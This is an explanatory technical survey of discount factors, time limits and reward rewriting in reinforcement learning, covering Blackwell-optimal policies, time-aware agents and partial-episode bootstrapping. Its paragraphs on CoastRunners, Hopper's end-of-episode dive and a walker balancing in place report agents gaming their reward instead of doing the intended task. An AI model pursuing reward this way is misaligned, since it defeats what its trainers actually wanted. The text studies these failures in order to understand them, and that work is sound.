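With these values of m and r∞, transitions must be deterministic and rewards must be −1, 0 or 1. So few kinds of task fit this description that each can be checked by hand, and γ_bw does not exceed 0.5 in any of them. It reaches 0.5 in a task that offers a choice between a reward of 0 forever and a reward of −1 now followed by 1 at every later step. The effective horizon these tasks actually require is at most 2 steps.

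For the running example, with six states and rewards up to 3, the formula gives η of about 10⁻⁶⁵, although any γ above 0.803 is enough. The bound has to cover the worst possible task with these numbers, so it is a poor guide to a typical one. Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that tighter bounds are possible, since Rump's theorem covers all polynomials with whole-number coefficients, not only those that arise from MDPs.

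The bound is mainly useful in theory. It shows that a computer can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving one ordinary discounted problem, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the task's description, without any assumption about how the states connect. The method would still need more precise arithmetic than standard double-precision numbers allow. These have about 16 significant digits, so a computer would round 1 − 10⁻⁶⁵ to exactly 1.

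Earlier methods avoid choosing a γ close to 1 but are more complicated. One, which goes back to Smallwood and to Hordijk and colleagues, covers the whole range of γ at once by solving linear programs whose entries are power series instead of numbers. Grand-Clément and Petrik know of no guarantee on its running time. Another solves a nested set of optimality equations, with three linear programs at each of S + 1 stages. More recently, *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions* (Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, 2025) gGave new guarantees on how much computation is needed, according to Boone and Tuynman's *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025).

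### A distant reward and a nearby distraction

All of these methods need a full description of the task, but a reinforcement learning agent usually starts without one, and its trainer still has to choose γ. A single value high enough for every likely task, perhaps 0.999, would be convenient.

In *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Denis (2019) rules this out with a simple family of tasks called distracting long horizon problems. The agent can stay in one state and collect a small reward r_d at every step, or go to a state D steps away and collect a larger reward R_max at every step. All other rewards are zero. The running example has nearly the same structure, except that Denis's agent can always walk back.

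By the same comparison as in that example, going is better when

γ > (r_d/R_max)^(1/D).

| r_d/R_max | Distance D | Threshold for γ | Effective horizon at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.955 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.9954 | 218 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.9993 | 1,443 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.9999 | 9,492 |

The threshold rises with the distance. It also rises as the two rewards become more alike, because a smaller improvement takes longer to make up for the reward missed during the journey. For long distances, the effective horizon at the threshold is close to D / ln(R_max/r_d).

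For any γ a trainer fixes in advance, some task in this family needs a higher one. If the nearby reward is 1% of the distant one, γ = 0.99 fails once the distance reaches 459 steps, and γ = 0.999 fails at 4,603. Knowing the distance is not enough if the rewards are unknown. At γ = 0.99 and a distance of 100 steps, for example, the agent stays put whenever the nearby reward is more than about 37% of the distant one. Denis states the general result that a trainer who knows all three quantities can calculate a sufficient γ, but if only two are known, any γ chosen in advance may be too low. He suggests that an agent could first learn the three quantities and then use them to set γ, but he does not develop the method.

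Even when γ is above the threshold, approximate learning may not find the best long-run policy. In the running example at γ = 0.81, walking is worth 5.51 and staying is worth 5.26. An algorithm guaranteed to come within 5% of the optimal value could return either policy, although staying earns only a third as much as walking in the long run.

Denis tested this on a small distracting problem, using delayed Q-learning, an algorithm with a proven limit on its error. The threshold was about 0.84725. In the first set of five runs, he set γ above the threshold by less than 10⁻¹⁰ and allowed an error of 0.05. The agent ended up staying at the small reward in every run, after about 26 billion steps on average. In the second set, he set γ to 0.85 and allowed an error of 0.1. The agent found the Blackwell-optimal policy in all five runs, after about 100 billion steps.

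The first set shows that an algorithm can meet its guarantee and still return a policy with a much lower gain. The second set is harder to interpret. The measured difference in value between the two policies was about 0.0025, far less than the algorithm's allowed error, so its guarantee does not explain why it succeeded every time. Denis also changed γ and the allowed error together, so it is difficult to say how much the higher γ contributed. The paper is a preprint that he marked as work in progress.

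He also proposes scoring policies by Blackwell regret, which measures how much less a policy is worth than a Blackwell-optimal one. For an agent trained with too low a discount factor, he measures this difference at the threshold. But in his own family of tasks, staying and going are worth the same at the threshold, so an agent that stays with the small reward forever has zero regret, even though this is the failure the tasks illustrate. Measuring at any higher γ would avoid the problem.

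Denis applies the idea to an OpenAI example in which an agent playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* drove in circles collecting rewards instead of finishing the race. OpenAI attributed this to a faulty reward function. Denis suggests that the discount factor may instead have been too low for the agent to value finishing. That could be the cause if finishing led to a higher stream of rewards. But if finishing gives a reward only once and circling gives rewards for as long as the boat keeps going, then circling has the higher gain, and raising γ makes it more attractive. Denis reports no experiment on the game, so his explanation remains a conjecture.

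### Learning such a policy from data

An agent that learns from experience faces a further difficulty, because a very small change in the task can make the threshold γ_bw jump. Suppose one option pays 2 at every step plus a single bonus of 1 at the start, and the other pays 2 + θ at every step. The second is better when θ/(1−γ) > 1, or γ > 1 − θ. If θ is 0.001, the second option is Blackwell optimal and γ_bw is 0.999. If θ is 0, the first option is better at every γ and γ_bw is 0. The threshold therefore approaches 1 as a positive θ shrinks, then drops to 0 when θ reaches zero.

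Boone and Tuynman build their analysis around a task of this kind, in which only θ is unknown. With noisy rewards, no amount of data can establish that θ is exactly zero rather than slightly positive, yet the Blackwell-optimal policy is different in the two cases. When θ is zero, an algorithm that solves the task as estimated from data will keep making mistakes, because its estimate of θ will be slightly positive about half the time.

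Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, treats small differences between policies as ties. It tries actions uniformly at random, builds a model of the task from the results, and keeps every policy whose gain in that model is within a tolerance of the highest. It then compares those policies on bias, and continues through the later criteria as far as the user has asked. After t steps the tolerance is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and about 0.03 after a million. Sampling error shrinks faster than the tolerance, so true ties eventually stay within it and any real difference eventually exceeds it. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero for every criterion. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, since otherwise it might be trapped before it has seen the best rewards.

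Knowing that the error eventually vanishes is not enough to decide when to stop training. A trainer who wants to stop with, say, 95% confidence that the current policy is optimal needs a rule for when that confidence has been reached. Boone and Tuynman show that this is possible only in tasks with a single Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal in their sense if no single change of action leads to a higher gain, and no change that keeps the gain the same improves the immediate reward plus the bias that follows. When several policies meet this condition, a change to the task that is too small to detect can make any one of them the only policy with the highest gain, so no finite amount of data can rule out the others.

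The condition for certifying a policy as optimal is the same at every level, from average optimality to Blackwell optimality. Although Blackwell optimality is stricter, a certificate is possible in the same set of tasks. The paper leaves open whether the extra strictness affects how much data an algorithm needs.

Exact ties, which make the condition fail, are unlikely when the rewards and probabilities are measured from the real world. They are common in tasks that people design, such as a symmetrical gridworld with two equally short routes to the goal. The missing certificate does little harm in the gridworld, because either route works equally well. Boone and Tuynman suggest looking for nearly optimal policies instead, which removes the need to settle exact ties.

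### Where no such policy exists

Outside ordinary finite MDPs, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist. Pitera and Stettner point out that with infinitely many states there are counterexamples unless the task meets further conditions. For risk-sensitive agents, whose best action can depend on how many steps have passed, they give a weaker result, which assumes that every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, an agent that always follows the rule that the optimal discounted policy uses at step n is optimal for the long-run, risk-sensitive average. How close the discount factor has to be may depend on n.

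Robust MDPs are a more surprising exception, since their states and actions can be finite. In a robust MDP, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie somewhere in an uncertainty set, and judges each policy by the worst case in that set. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct one in which the agent chooses once between two actions and neither is Blackwell-optimal. Each action has its own uncertainty set, and the boundaries of the two sets cross infinitely many times. As γ rises towards 1, the worst case for each action moves along its boundary, and the better action changes at every crossing. The actions therefore tie at infinitely many values of γ that converge to 1, which the proof for ordinary finite MDPs rules out.

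The practical loss is small in tasks of this type, where the worst case for each action in each state is independent of the others. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that some fixed policy is still almost optimal when the discount factor is near 1. For any margin, there is a discount factor above which this policy's return, multiplied by 1−γ to put it on a per-step scale, is within that margin of the best possible. The policies with this property are exactly the average-optimal ones. A Blackwell-optimal policy also exists if the uncertainty sets are defined by ordinary formulas built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, because the values of policies then cannot cross infinitely often. Nearly all the sets used in practice meet this condition, so the counterexample matters mostly for proofs.

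The more serious failures occur when one unknown number affects several of the actions available in a state, so the worst case cannot be chosen separately for each action. Then even an average-optimal policy may not exist. In one example by Grand-Clément and colleagues, an agent that tries a certain action with a small probability ε at each step can guarantee an average reward of at least 1 − ε. The guarantee approaches its upper limit of 1 as ε shrinks, but an agent that never tries the action can guarantee nothing, so no policy reaches that limit.

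Another example is the Big Match, a game in which the agent either continues or stops for good at each step. Continuing forever earns p per step on average and stopping earns 1−p, where p is an unknown number between 0 and 1. An agent that chooses between the two with equal probability on the first step and keeps to that choice averages 1/2 whatever p is. The discount-optimal policy stops with probability 1−γ at every step, so it lasts for about one effective horizon. It is certain to stop eventually, and if p is 1 it earns nothing from then on, so its guaranteed average reward is 0 for every γ below 1.

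## How episode length and time limits change the optimal policy

With a fixed horizon, an agent that returns to a state has fewer steps left to earn rewards than it had before, so the best action can depend on the time remaining as well as on the state. With ordinary discounting over an endless future, the agent faces the same problem each time it returns to a state.

### Backward induction

Backward induction finds the optimal policy for a fixed horizon by starting from the end. Let V(s, k) be the highest expected total that an agent in state s can still earn with k steps left. With no steps left it can earn nothing, so V(s, 0) = 0 in every state. The other values follow one step at a time:

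V(s, k) = max over a of E[ r + V(s′, k−1) ]

The action that achieves the maximum is the best one in state s with k steps left. The full policy is a table with an entry for each pair of state and number of steps left.

A task from Pardo and colleagues illustrates the method. A car is stuck in a slow queue, and the only reward is 1 for reaching an exit nine slots ahead. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode.

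Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, the agent should risk overtaking, since that has an 80% chance of getting the car out, compared with 50% for staying in the queue. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue and overtake only if that fails, which gets the car out with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking at once would give 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, if the remaining 10% of attempts leave the car where it was.

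### The running example with a fixed horizon

In the running example, an agent with H steps left and no discounting earns H by staying at home. Walking earns 3(H − 5) if H is at least 5, and nothing otherwise. Walking is better when 3(H − 5) > H, or H > 7.5. The agent should therefore stay with seven steps left, earning 7 instead of 6, and leave with eight, earning 9 instead of 8.

The rough estimate of the discounted threshold, calculated earlier from gain and bias, was also 7.5. With a fixed horizon H of at least five steps, 7.5 is exact because each policy's total reward equals its gain times H plus its bias.

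The true discounted threshold, γ ≈ 0.803, has an effective horizon of only about five steps. The two measures correspond loosely, as changing the reward at the far place shows.

| Far reward per step | Shortest fixed horizon at which walking is better | Effective horizon at the discounted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 56 | 53.0 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 6 | 2.0 |

The relative difference between the two columns is small when the far reward is only slightly better than the near one, and it increases as the far reward grows. With a fixed horizon of five steps or fewer, no far reward justifies the walk, however large, because it would arrive after the horizon. A discounted agent gives some weight to every future step, so a large enough reward can outweigh any delay.

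Replacing a seven-step limit with a discount factor that has an effective horizon of seven steps (γ ≈ 0.857) changes the optimal policy from staying to walking, because at that γ walking is worth 9.7 and staying is worth 7.

### Random endings and fixed endings

A constant chance of stopping and a fixed time limit can lead to different best choices even when the average episode length is the same. If we treat discounting as a constant chance of stopping, the average episode at γ = 0.857 lasts seven steps. An agent that sets out for the far place has a 46% chance of surviving to collect its first reward there. If it does, it can expect to collect seven rewards, because the chance of stopping has not changed. Those rewards are worth 21, so the expected value of setting out is 46% of 21, or about 9.7. Under a fixed limit of seven steps, the agent is certain to arrive but has only two steps left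 to collect rewards.

If the chance of stopping is constant, the agent can't predict from elapsed time how long it has left, so it has no reason to behave differently late in an episode. Under a fixed limit, it may take risks near the end that would be foolish earlier, because the episode stops before most of the consequences arrive.

Some episodes fall between these two cases because they end at random, with a probability that changes over time. Iida and Mori (1996), in *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon*, show that such a task may have no optimal policy that depends only on the state, even if the policy can choose actions at random. In their example, a firm stocks a product without knowing when it will be discontinued. If the product lasts three periods on average, the best first order falls from 8 units to 5 as the spread of possible lifetimes widens, because an early end becomes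 more likely. The best first action can therefore depend on how episode lengths vary as well as on their average.

### When a long horizon acts like an infinite one

If the end is far enough away, a discounting agent can ignore it when choosing its first action. Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that when the horizon is long enough, any optimal first action is also optimal for an infinite horizon, and he gave an upper bound on the length required. Jacobson, Shimkin and Shwartz (2003), in *Markov Decision Processes with Slow Scale Periodic Decisions*, explain intuitively that the horizon looks infinite at the start of a long task, so one fixed rule (the "turnpike") works. As the end approaches, the agent may need rules that change with the time left.

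*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof. In the infinite-horizon problem, let Δ be the smallest amount by which any non-optimal action falls short of the best action in the same state. With finitely many states and actions, Δ is greater than zero. Each step added to a finite horizon multiplies the largest error, measured against the infinite-horizon values, by at most γ, so the errors shrink toward zero. Once they are all below Δ/2, no action that is non-optimal for the infinite horizon can be the best first action for the finite one. The turnpike integer is the smallest number of steps from which this always holds.

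In the running example with both discounting and a fixed horizon, leaving home is better when γ^H < (3γ⁵ − 1)/2.

| γ | Effective horizon | Shortest fixed horizon at which the agent should leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.803 | 5.1 | 33 |
| 0.81 | 5.3 | 18 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8 |

Here the effective horizon is a misleading measure of how far ahead the agent must plan, because it grows as γ rises while the planning horizon shrinks. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* explains why the two can differ. Total values converge at a rate set by the discount factor, but optimal actions depend on differences in value between states, which can converge at a different rate.

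Close to the switching point at 0.803, the required horizon grows without limit. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* proves that the turnpike integer is finite at every fixed discount factor, yet goes to infinity near certain values of γ in all but some exceptional tasks. The paper gives this as a warning about rolling-horizon planning, in which an agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. At γ = 0.81, an agent in the running example that plans 15 steps ahead will decide to stay at every step and never leave, although leaving is optimal.

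Without discounting, the optimal first action may keep changing as the horizon grows. Piunovskiy proves that with a long enough horizon, the agent will begin with average-optimal rules, which maximize the average reward per step, if each extra step eventually adds nearly the same amount to the value of every state. The running example meets this condition because, once the horizon reaches eight steps, each extra step adds 3 to the value of every state.

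He also gives an example in which the end affects the best action however far away it is. It amounts to an agent with a limited supply that chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 2 and uses two units, while the second gives slightly more but occasionally uses three. The second action is best at every even supply, however large, and the first is best at every odd supply of three or more. The first gives more reward per unit, but when the supply is even, losing an extra unit does not reduce the number of actions the agent can still take, because it can use a single leftover unit for a final action.

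### Giving the agent a clock

Most reinforcement learning agents choose actions from an observation that does not include the time. Pardo and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when the time limit is part of the task. States that look identical to the agent can then require different actions, which violates the Markov property because the observation lacks relevant information. They propose time-awareness, which means adding the number of remaining steps to the observation. They credit Daishi Harada with showing the importance of time in such tasks in 1997, and say researchers had largely overlooked it since.

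The simplest example from Pardo and colleagues is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping traps it in a state that gives a reward of −1 at every later step, so the best policy is to wait and then jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the time step can't do this, and Pardo and colleagues say its best policy is never to jump. This is true for limits of three steps or more, but with a limit of two, an undiscounted agent that jumps with probability one half at each step earns 0.25 on average, compared with 0 for never jumping.

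An agent that can't observe how much time remains can also learn the wrong values for states. In another of their tasks, an agent on a grid receives a reward of 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of −1, standing still gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. They trained agents from random starting cells with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values, at γ = 0.99.

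The time-aware agent learned to go to the nearest goal if it had enough time and to stand still otherwise. The agent without a clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there. For a cell that isn't next to a goal, Pardo and colleagues calculate that the agent bootstraps from the next cell two thirds of the time. In the remaining third, the time limit has arrived and it counts nothing further. The value it learns is therefore

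v = −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × (value of the best neighbouring cell)

A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. The formula gives values of about 31, 20 and 12 for cells two, three and four moves away. But an agent four moves away cannot reach the goal in three steps, so the true value of that cell is 0 if the smaller goal is also out of reach. The hidden time limit has in effect replaced a discount factor of 0.99 with one of 0.66. The agent learns as though episodes ended at random, although they always end after three steps.

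For such an agent, the apparent chance that the episode will end in a given state also depends on its own behaviour. If it spends a whole episode of T steps in its starting state, it sees the episode end there once in T steps, but if it always leaves immediately, it never sees this happen. The values it is trying to learn therefore change with its policy.

Pardo and colleagues then compared agents with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. They used PPO, a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with ten random seeds per task. At γ = 0.99, the agent without a clock often performed as well as the agent with one at first, then stopped improving. In tasks such as walking, a better agent falls less often, so it reaches the time limit more often and gets more of the conflicting signals. At γ = 1, the conflicts were larger and the performance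 of the agent without a clock often collapsed.

The clock also changed what agents did at the end of an episode. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which the researchers call a "photo finish". The dive gains distance within the limit, but the robot would fall if the episode continued. At γ = 1, the agent without a clock learned to stay in place and collect the upright bonus.

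### Bootstrapping past the limit

The photo finish is correct behaviour if the task really lasts 300 steps. It is a failure if the trainer wants a robot that keeps hopping and has set the limit only to restart it from varied positions. For that purpose Pardo and colleagues propose partial-episode bootstrapping, which applies the rule for truncated episodes described earlier:

V(s) = E[ rewards up to the limit + γ^n · V(last state) ]

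where n is the number of steps from s to the limit. The agent then learns for an indefinite future, although each episode is short.

On the grid with two goals, this change alone made the agent head for the larger goal from every cell, which is optimal without a time limit. In the experiments on Hopper and a two-legged walker, agents trained on episodes of 300 steps and were tested for up to a million. Agents with bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO, including a version trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. One Hopper agent, trained on episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

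In a third task, the agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually just long enough to reach one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The agent with bootstrapping again reached far more targets.

Bootstrapping also helped agents learn from old experience. Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had found that a large buffer could seriously harm learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on a gridworld with a 200-step limit, averaging over 30 seeds. When they bootstrapped at the limit, learning was much faster and the size of the buffer made almost no difference. Their explanation is that the states in which time runs out change as the agent improves, so stored time-outs become misleading if the algorithm treats them as real endings.

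*Learning to Locomote* later tested the same change with another algorithm, TD3, and a different physics simulator. Over ten runs per task, bootstrapping at the time limit improved results significantly, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more easily. Because the change helped both algorithms, the benefit is less likely to be specific to PPO, although both papers used fairly simple simulated robots.

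The method depends on a good estimate of the last state's value. Pardo and colleagues note that if episodes are short and always start in the same place, the agent may never see enough of the task to estimate this well, so they recommend varying the starting state. They also explain why agents with neither remedy often perform reasonably well. The time limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, the observation may contain clues to the time, such as distance travelled, or γ may be low enough to keep the errors small.

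Towers and colleagues report that Gymnasium clearly separates truncation from termination, unlike OpenAI Gym, the earlier standard interface, and that it applies its time limits as truncation. The trainer still has to decide whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, as with a race over a fixed period or a limit imposed for safety, bootstrapping past the end would train the agent for the wrong objective.

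### Bonuses and costs at every step

Time limits matter most when the agent gains or loses reward at every step, because the total then grows with the length of the episode. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it remains active, plus 100 for finishing a job that takes 20 steps and ends the episode. Finishing as soon as possible earns 120, while never finishing earns H, the time limit in steps. The first is the better of the two when the limit is 100 steps, but never finishing earns more than eight times as much when the limit is 1,000.

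An agent that can track the time remaining can do better than either by stalling until 20 steps remain and then finishing, for a total of H + 100. For any limit above 20 steps, the optimal policy is to delay finishing for as long as possible. With discounting and no time limit, finishing is better than never finishing only if 100 > γ/(1−γ), so an agent should finish at γ = 0.99 and avoid finishing at γ = 0.995.

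Negative rewards can make the optimal policy change several times as the time limit H grows. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 at every step and has three options. It can give up immediately, which ends the episode with a total reward of −30. It can reach a goal 40 steps away that gives a reward of 20, for a total of −20. Or it can do nothing until the limit, for a total of −H.

| Time limit (steps) | Best policy | Total reward |
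|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | do nothing | −H |
| 31 to 39 | give up at once | −30 |
| 40 or more | go to the goal | −20 |

Shortening episodes from 50 steps to 35 to save computing time would make an agent that reaches the goal give up instead, even with the same reward function. Bootstrapping removes this effect if the limit is only a training convenience. At γ = 0.99, doing nothing forever is then worth −100, giving up −30 and going to the goal about −20, whatever the length of the training episodes. Potential-based shaping rewards need similar care, because a cut-off can leave one shaping term uncancelled.

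*Learning to Locomote* trained a simulated two-legged walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each time step on which it had not fallen, then compared the results without counting the bonus. The walker fell forward with no bonus, learned to walk with a bonus of 1, and balanced on the spot with a bonus of 5. Over a full episode of 1,000 time steps, standing still earns 5,000 from the bonus of 5 alone.

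## Rewriting a change of discount factor as a change of reward

A trainer can get the effect of a different discount factor by changing another part of the task instead. Three methods do this exactly: scaling rewards as time passes, adding a chance that the episode ends early, and adding part of the next state's value to each reward. In the formulas below, γ is the discount factor the agent keeps, and γ′ is the one whose effect the trainer wants.

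### Scaling rewards with time

A reward that arrives t steps after the start has a weight of γ^t. If the trainer multiplies it by (γ′/γ)^t, it contributes

γ^t · (γ′/γ)^t · r = γ′^t · r

which is what it would contribute under γ′. Every policy then has the same return from the start as it would under γ′, so the whole policy ordering carries over. For an agent already k steps into the episode, all remaining rewards have an extra factor of (γ′/γ)^k. This factor is the same for every option, so it does not affect the choice.

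*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) uses the case γ′ = 1, which means dividing each reward by γ^t. In a small task from the paper, going left gives 0.5 twice, and going right gives 0 and then 2. Going right has the higher total, 2 against 1, but an agent with γ = 0.25 goes left because the discounted return is 0.625 for left and 0.5 for right. Dividing the second reward by 0.25 raises it to 2 on the left and 8 on the right. The discounted returns then equal the undiscounted totals, 1 for left and 2 for right.

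The drawback is that the same action in the same state now gives a different reward at each step, so the learner has to keep track of the time step. If γ′ is larger than γ, the rewards also grow without limit. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies them by 1.1 per step, which is a factor of about 13,800 after 100 steps and more than 10⁴¹ after 1,000. The discounted sum stays finite, but a neural network would have to predict numbers of that size. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 shrinks a reward 100 steps away to less than a ten-thousandth of its size.

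The trainer can also put the time dependence in the discount factor. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, let the discount factor vary from step to step and exceed 1, provided the weights of all future rewards have a bounded sum. In their gridworld, changing the schedule of discount factors changed the route the algorithm learned. The agent's objective depends only on the product of weight and reward, so a schedule of discount factors and a schedule of reward multipliers can describe the same task.

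No reward function can preserve the whole ordering at γ = 0, where the agent counts only its first reward. Tessler and Mannor show this with three routes whose totals are 2, 1 and −1. The best and worst routes share their first step, so an agent with γ = 0 must rate them equally and cannot rank the middle route between them.

### Adding a chance of stopping

To lower the discount factor, the trainer can instead end the episode at random. Suppose that after every step, whatever the agent did, the episode stops with probability 1 − γ′/γ and gives no further reward. The agent reaches the next state's value only with probability γ′/γ, so the Bellman equation becomes

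V(s) = E[ r + γ · (γ′/γ) · V(s′) ] = E[ r + γ′V(s′) ]

which is the equation for γ′. Every policy has the same value in every state as it would under γ′, and the trainer needs neither a clock nor any knowledge of the values. Strictly, this changes the transitions and leaves the rewards alone.

Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to keeping it at 0.99 and adding a chance of about 9% per step that the episode stops. In the running example, an agent that leaves home then has a 62% chance of completing the five-step walk. Discounting at 0.99 over those steps leaves 95% of the value, and being at the far place is worth 30. Multiplying the three unrounded figures gives 17.71, the value of walking at γ = 0.9.

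Tannira and Bettencourt measure discount rates as −ln γ, and on this scale the two effects add. The original discount factor of 0.99 contributes about 0.010 per step and the 9% chance of stopping contributes 0.095. The total is 0.105, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9.

Random stopping can't raise the discount factor. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 would take a stopping chance of −10%.

### Adding the next state's value

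The third method works in both directions and needs no clock. The agent keeps γ, and the trainer changes the reward for taking action a in state s to

r(s, a) + (γ′ − γ) · E[V(s′)]

where V is the optimal value function under γ′. The optimal policies are then exactly those of the original task under γ′.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let Q be the optimal Q-function under γ′, so that Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ′E[V(s′)]. Splitting γ′ into (γ′ − γ) + γ gives

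Q(s, a) = [ r(s, a) + (γ′ − γ)E[V(s′)] ] + γE[V(s′)]

and V(s) is still the largest Q(s, a) available in s. This is the Bellman optimality equation for a task with discount factor γ and the reward in the large brackets. For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so Q is the optimal Q-function of the new task as well. An optimal agent picks an action with the highest Q, so the two tasks have the same optimal policies.

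In the running example, an agent with γ = 0.75 stays at home. To make it behave as though γ were 0.9, the trainer adds 0.15 times the next state's value at γ = 0.9 to the reward for each step.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward | Q at γ = 0.75 with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 0.15 × 17.71 = 2.66 | 3.66 | 16.94 |
| Leave home | 0 | 0.15 × 19.68 = 2.95 | 2.95 | 17.71 |
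| Last step of the walk | 0 | 0.15 × 30 = 4.50 | 4.50 | 27.00 |
| Stay at the far place | 3 | 0.15 × 30 = 4.50 | 7.50 | 30.00 |

The last column matches the Q-values of the original task at γ = 0.9, and the agent leaves home. The walk originally gave no reward until the end, but now each step gives a larger reward than the one before.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, proves a more general version of this result. He starts from axioms about rational preferences, which allow the discount factor to depend on the state and action. For any fixed γ below 1, he shows that exactly one reward function reproduces the optimal values and Q-values that those preferences imply. If the preferences correspond to ordinary discounting at γ′, this is the reward function given above. Other reward functions can preserve the optimal policies, but they change the Q-values.

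The added term is not a potential difference, since it adds value for the next state without subtracting any for the current one. The trainer must also know V to compute it, which normally means having already solved the task at γ′. At γ = 0 the new reward is Q, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward, and all the planning is done beforehand, in computing that reward.

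### What happens to the other policies

Adding the next state's value preserves the best policies but can change how the others rank. The loss from an action is V(s) − Q(s, a), the amount of return the agent gives up by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. A policy's total loss is the expected sum of these losses, discounted by how far in the future they occur. V and Q are the same in both tasks, so the loss from each action is too, but the original task discounts these losses at γ′ and the rewritten one at γ.

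In the running example, staying at home for one extra step lowers the return by 0.77. Staying forever therefore lowers it by 7.71 at γ′ = 0.9, but by only 3.09 in the rewritten task at γ = 0.75. The value of staying forever is 14.63 in the rewritten task, when it should be 10, because the new reward for staying includes the value of being able to leave later, even if the agent never does.

This can rank two suboptimal policies in the wrong order. Suppose an agent can collect 10 now and 12 one step later, so the best policy is to collect both. Policy A skips the first reward and policy B skips the second. At γ′ = 0.9, A is better, with 10.8 against 10. Rewriting the task for γ = 0.75 adds 1.8 to the first step's reward, whichever action the agent takes. Collecting both is still worth 20.8, but A is now worth 10.8 and B is worth 11.8. An agent that could collect only one reward would therefore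 take the first, even though the second is worth more at γ′ = 0.9.

Pitis thinks this could be serious because an agent may never find the optimal policy. His example is a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down but not climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50 and staying on the middle path is worth 0, but under the reward function fitted to the optimal behaviour at γ = 0.9, their values are −30 and −20, which reverses their order.

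A policy that is within some margin of optimal in every state of the rewritten task can lose up to (1−γ)/(1−γ′) times that margin under γ′. This factor is 2.5 in the running example, where staying at home incurs exactly the maximum loss, and 10 for an agent that trains with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99.

### Learning a replacement reward

Tessler and Mannor want an agent to maximise its total undiscounted reward over a known number of steps, but its learning algorithm only works well at a lower γ. Their method, reward tweaking, learns a replacement reward function for the agent to use at that γ.

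The proof that a suitable reward exists adds a value term with γ′ = 1, computed separately for each number of steps left. The term is calculated as if the agent takes the optimal action, whatever it actually does, so it is the same for every action in a given state. This is enough in the proof's setting, where the reward depends only on the state, as long as γ is above 0, but not when actions in the same state give different rewards. For example, an agent with γ = 0.75 takes 10 now over 12 one step later, because it values the later reward at 9, and adding the same amount to both options will not make it wait.

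In practice the optimal values are unknown, so reward tweaking uses recorded trajectories instead. It compares pairs of trajectories, or parts of them, to find which had the higher undiscounted total under the original reward. It then uses logistic regression to fit the replacement reward so that the same one has the higher *discounted* total. The agent trains on the current replacement reward, its new trajectories go into the record, and the fitting continues.

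Tessler and Mannor illustrate a correct replacement reward on a small grid where each step gives a reward of −1, except in a puddle, where it gives −0.5. The best possible total is −6.5, but with a discount factor below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and gets −11. With rewards calculated from their formula, even an agent that considers only the immediate reward reaches the goal. The formula already uses the optimal values, so the example shows the result the method is meant to achieve.

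The method offers little protection if the learned reward is wrong. Tessler and Mannor argue informally that it converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps seeing every possible trajectory. Their formal bounds cover errors in the agent's estimate of the transitions, but assume the learned reward is correct. On a simulated hopping robot, the method raised average scores at discount factors up to 0.99. However, they fitted the reward to segments of at most 100 steps from 1,000-step episodes, so its ranking of whole episodes depended on extrapolation.

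### Using the value of an existing policy

A trainer who doesn't know the optimal values may still be able to estimate the value of an existing policy π. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) prove in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* that if the added term uses the value of π under γ′, the optimal policy of the modified task is at least as good as π in every state. It is strictly better in at least one state unless π was already optimal.

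In the running example, suppose π stays at home forever. At γ′ = 0.9, its value is 10 at home and 19.68 at the first point on the path, where the agent can only keep walking. With these values in the added term, staying forever is worth 10 at γ = 0.75 and leaving is worth 17.71, so the agent leaves, and a single round finds the optimal policy. But an agent that had only ever stayed at home would have no data for estimating the 19.68.

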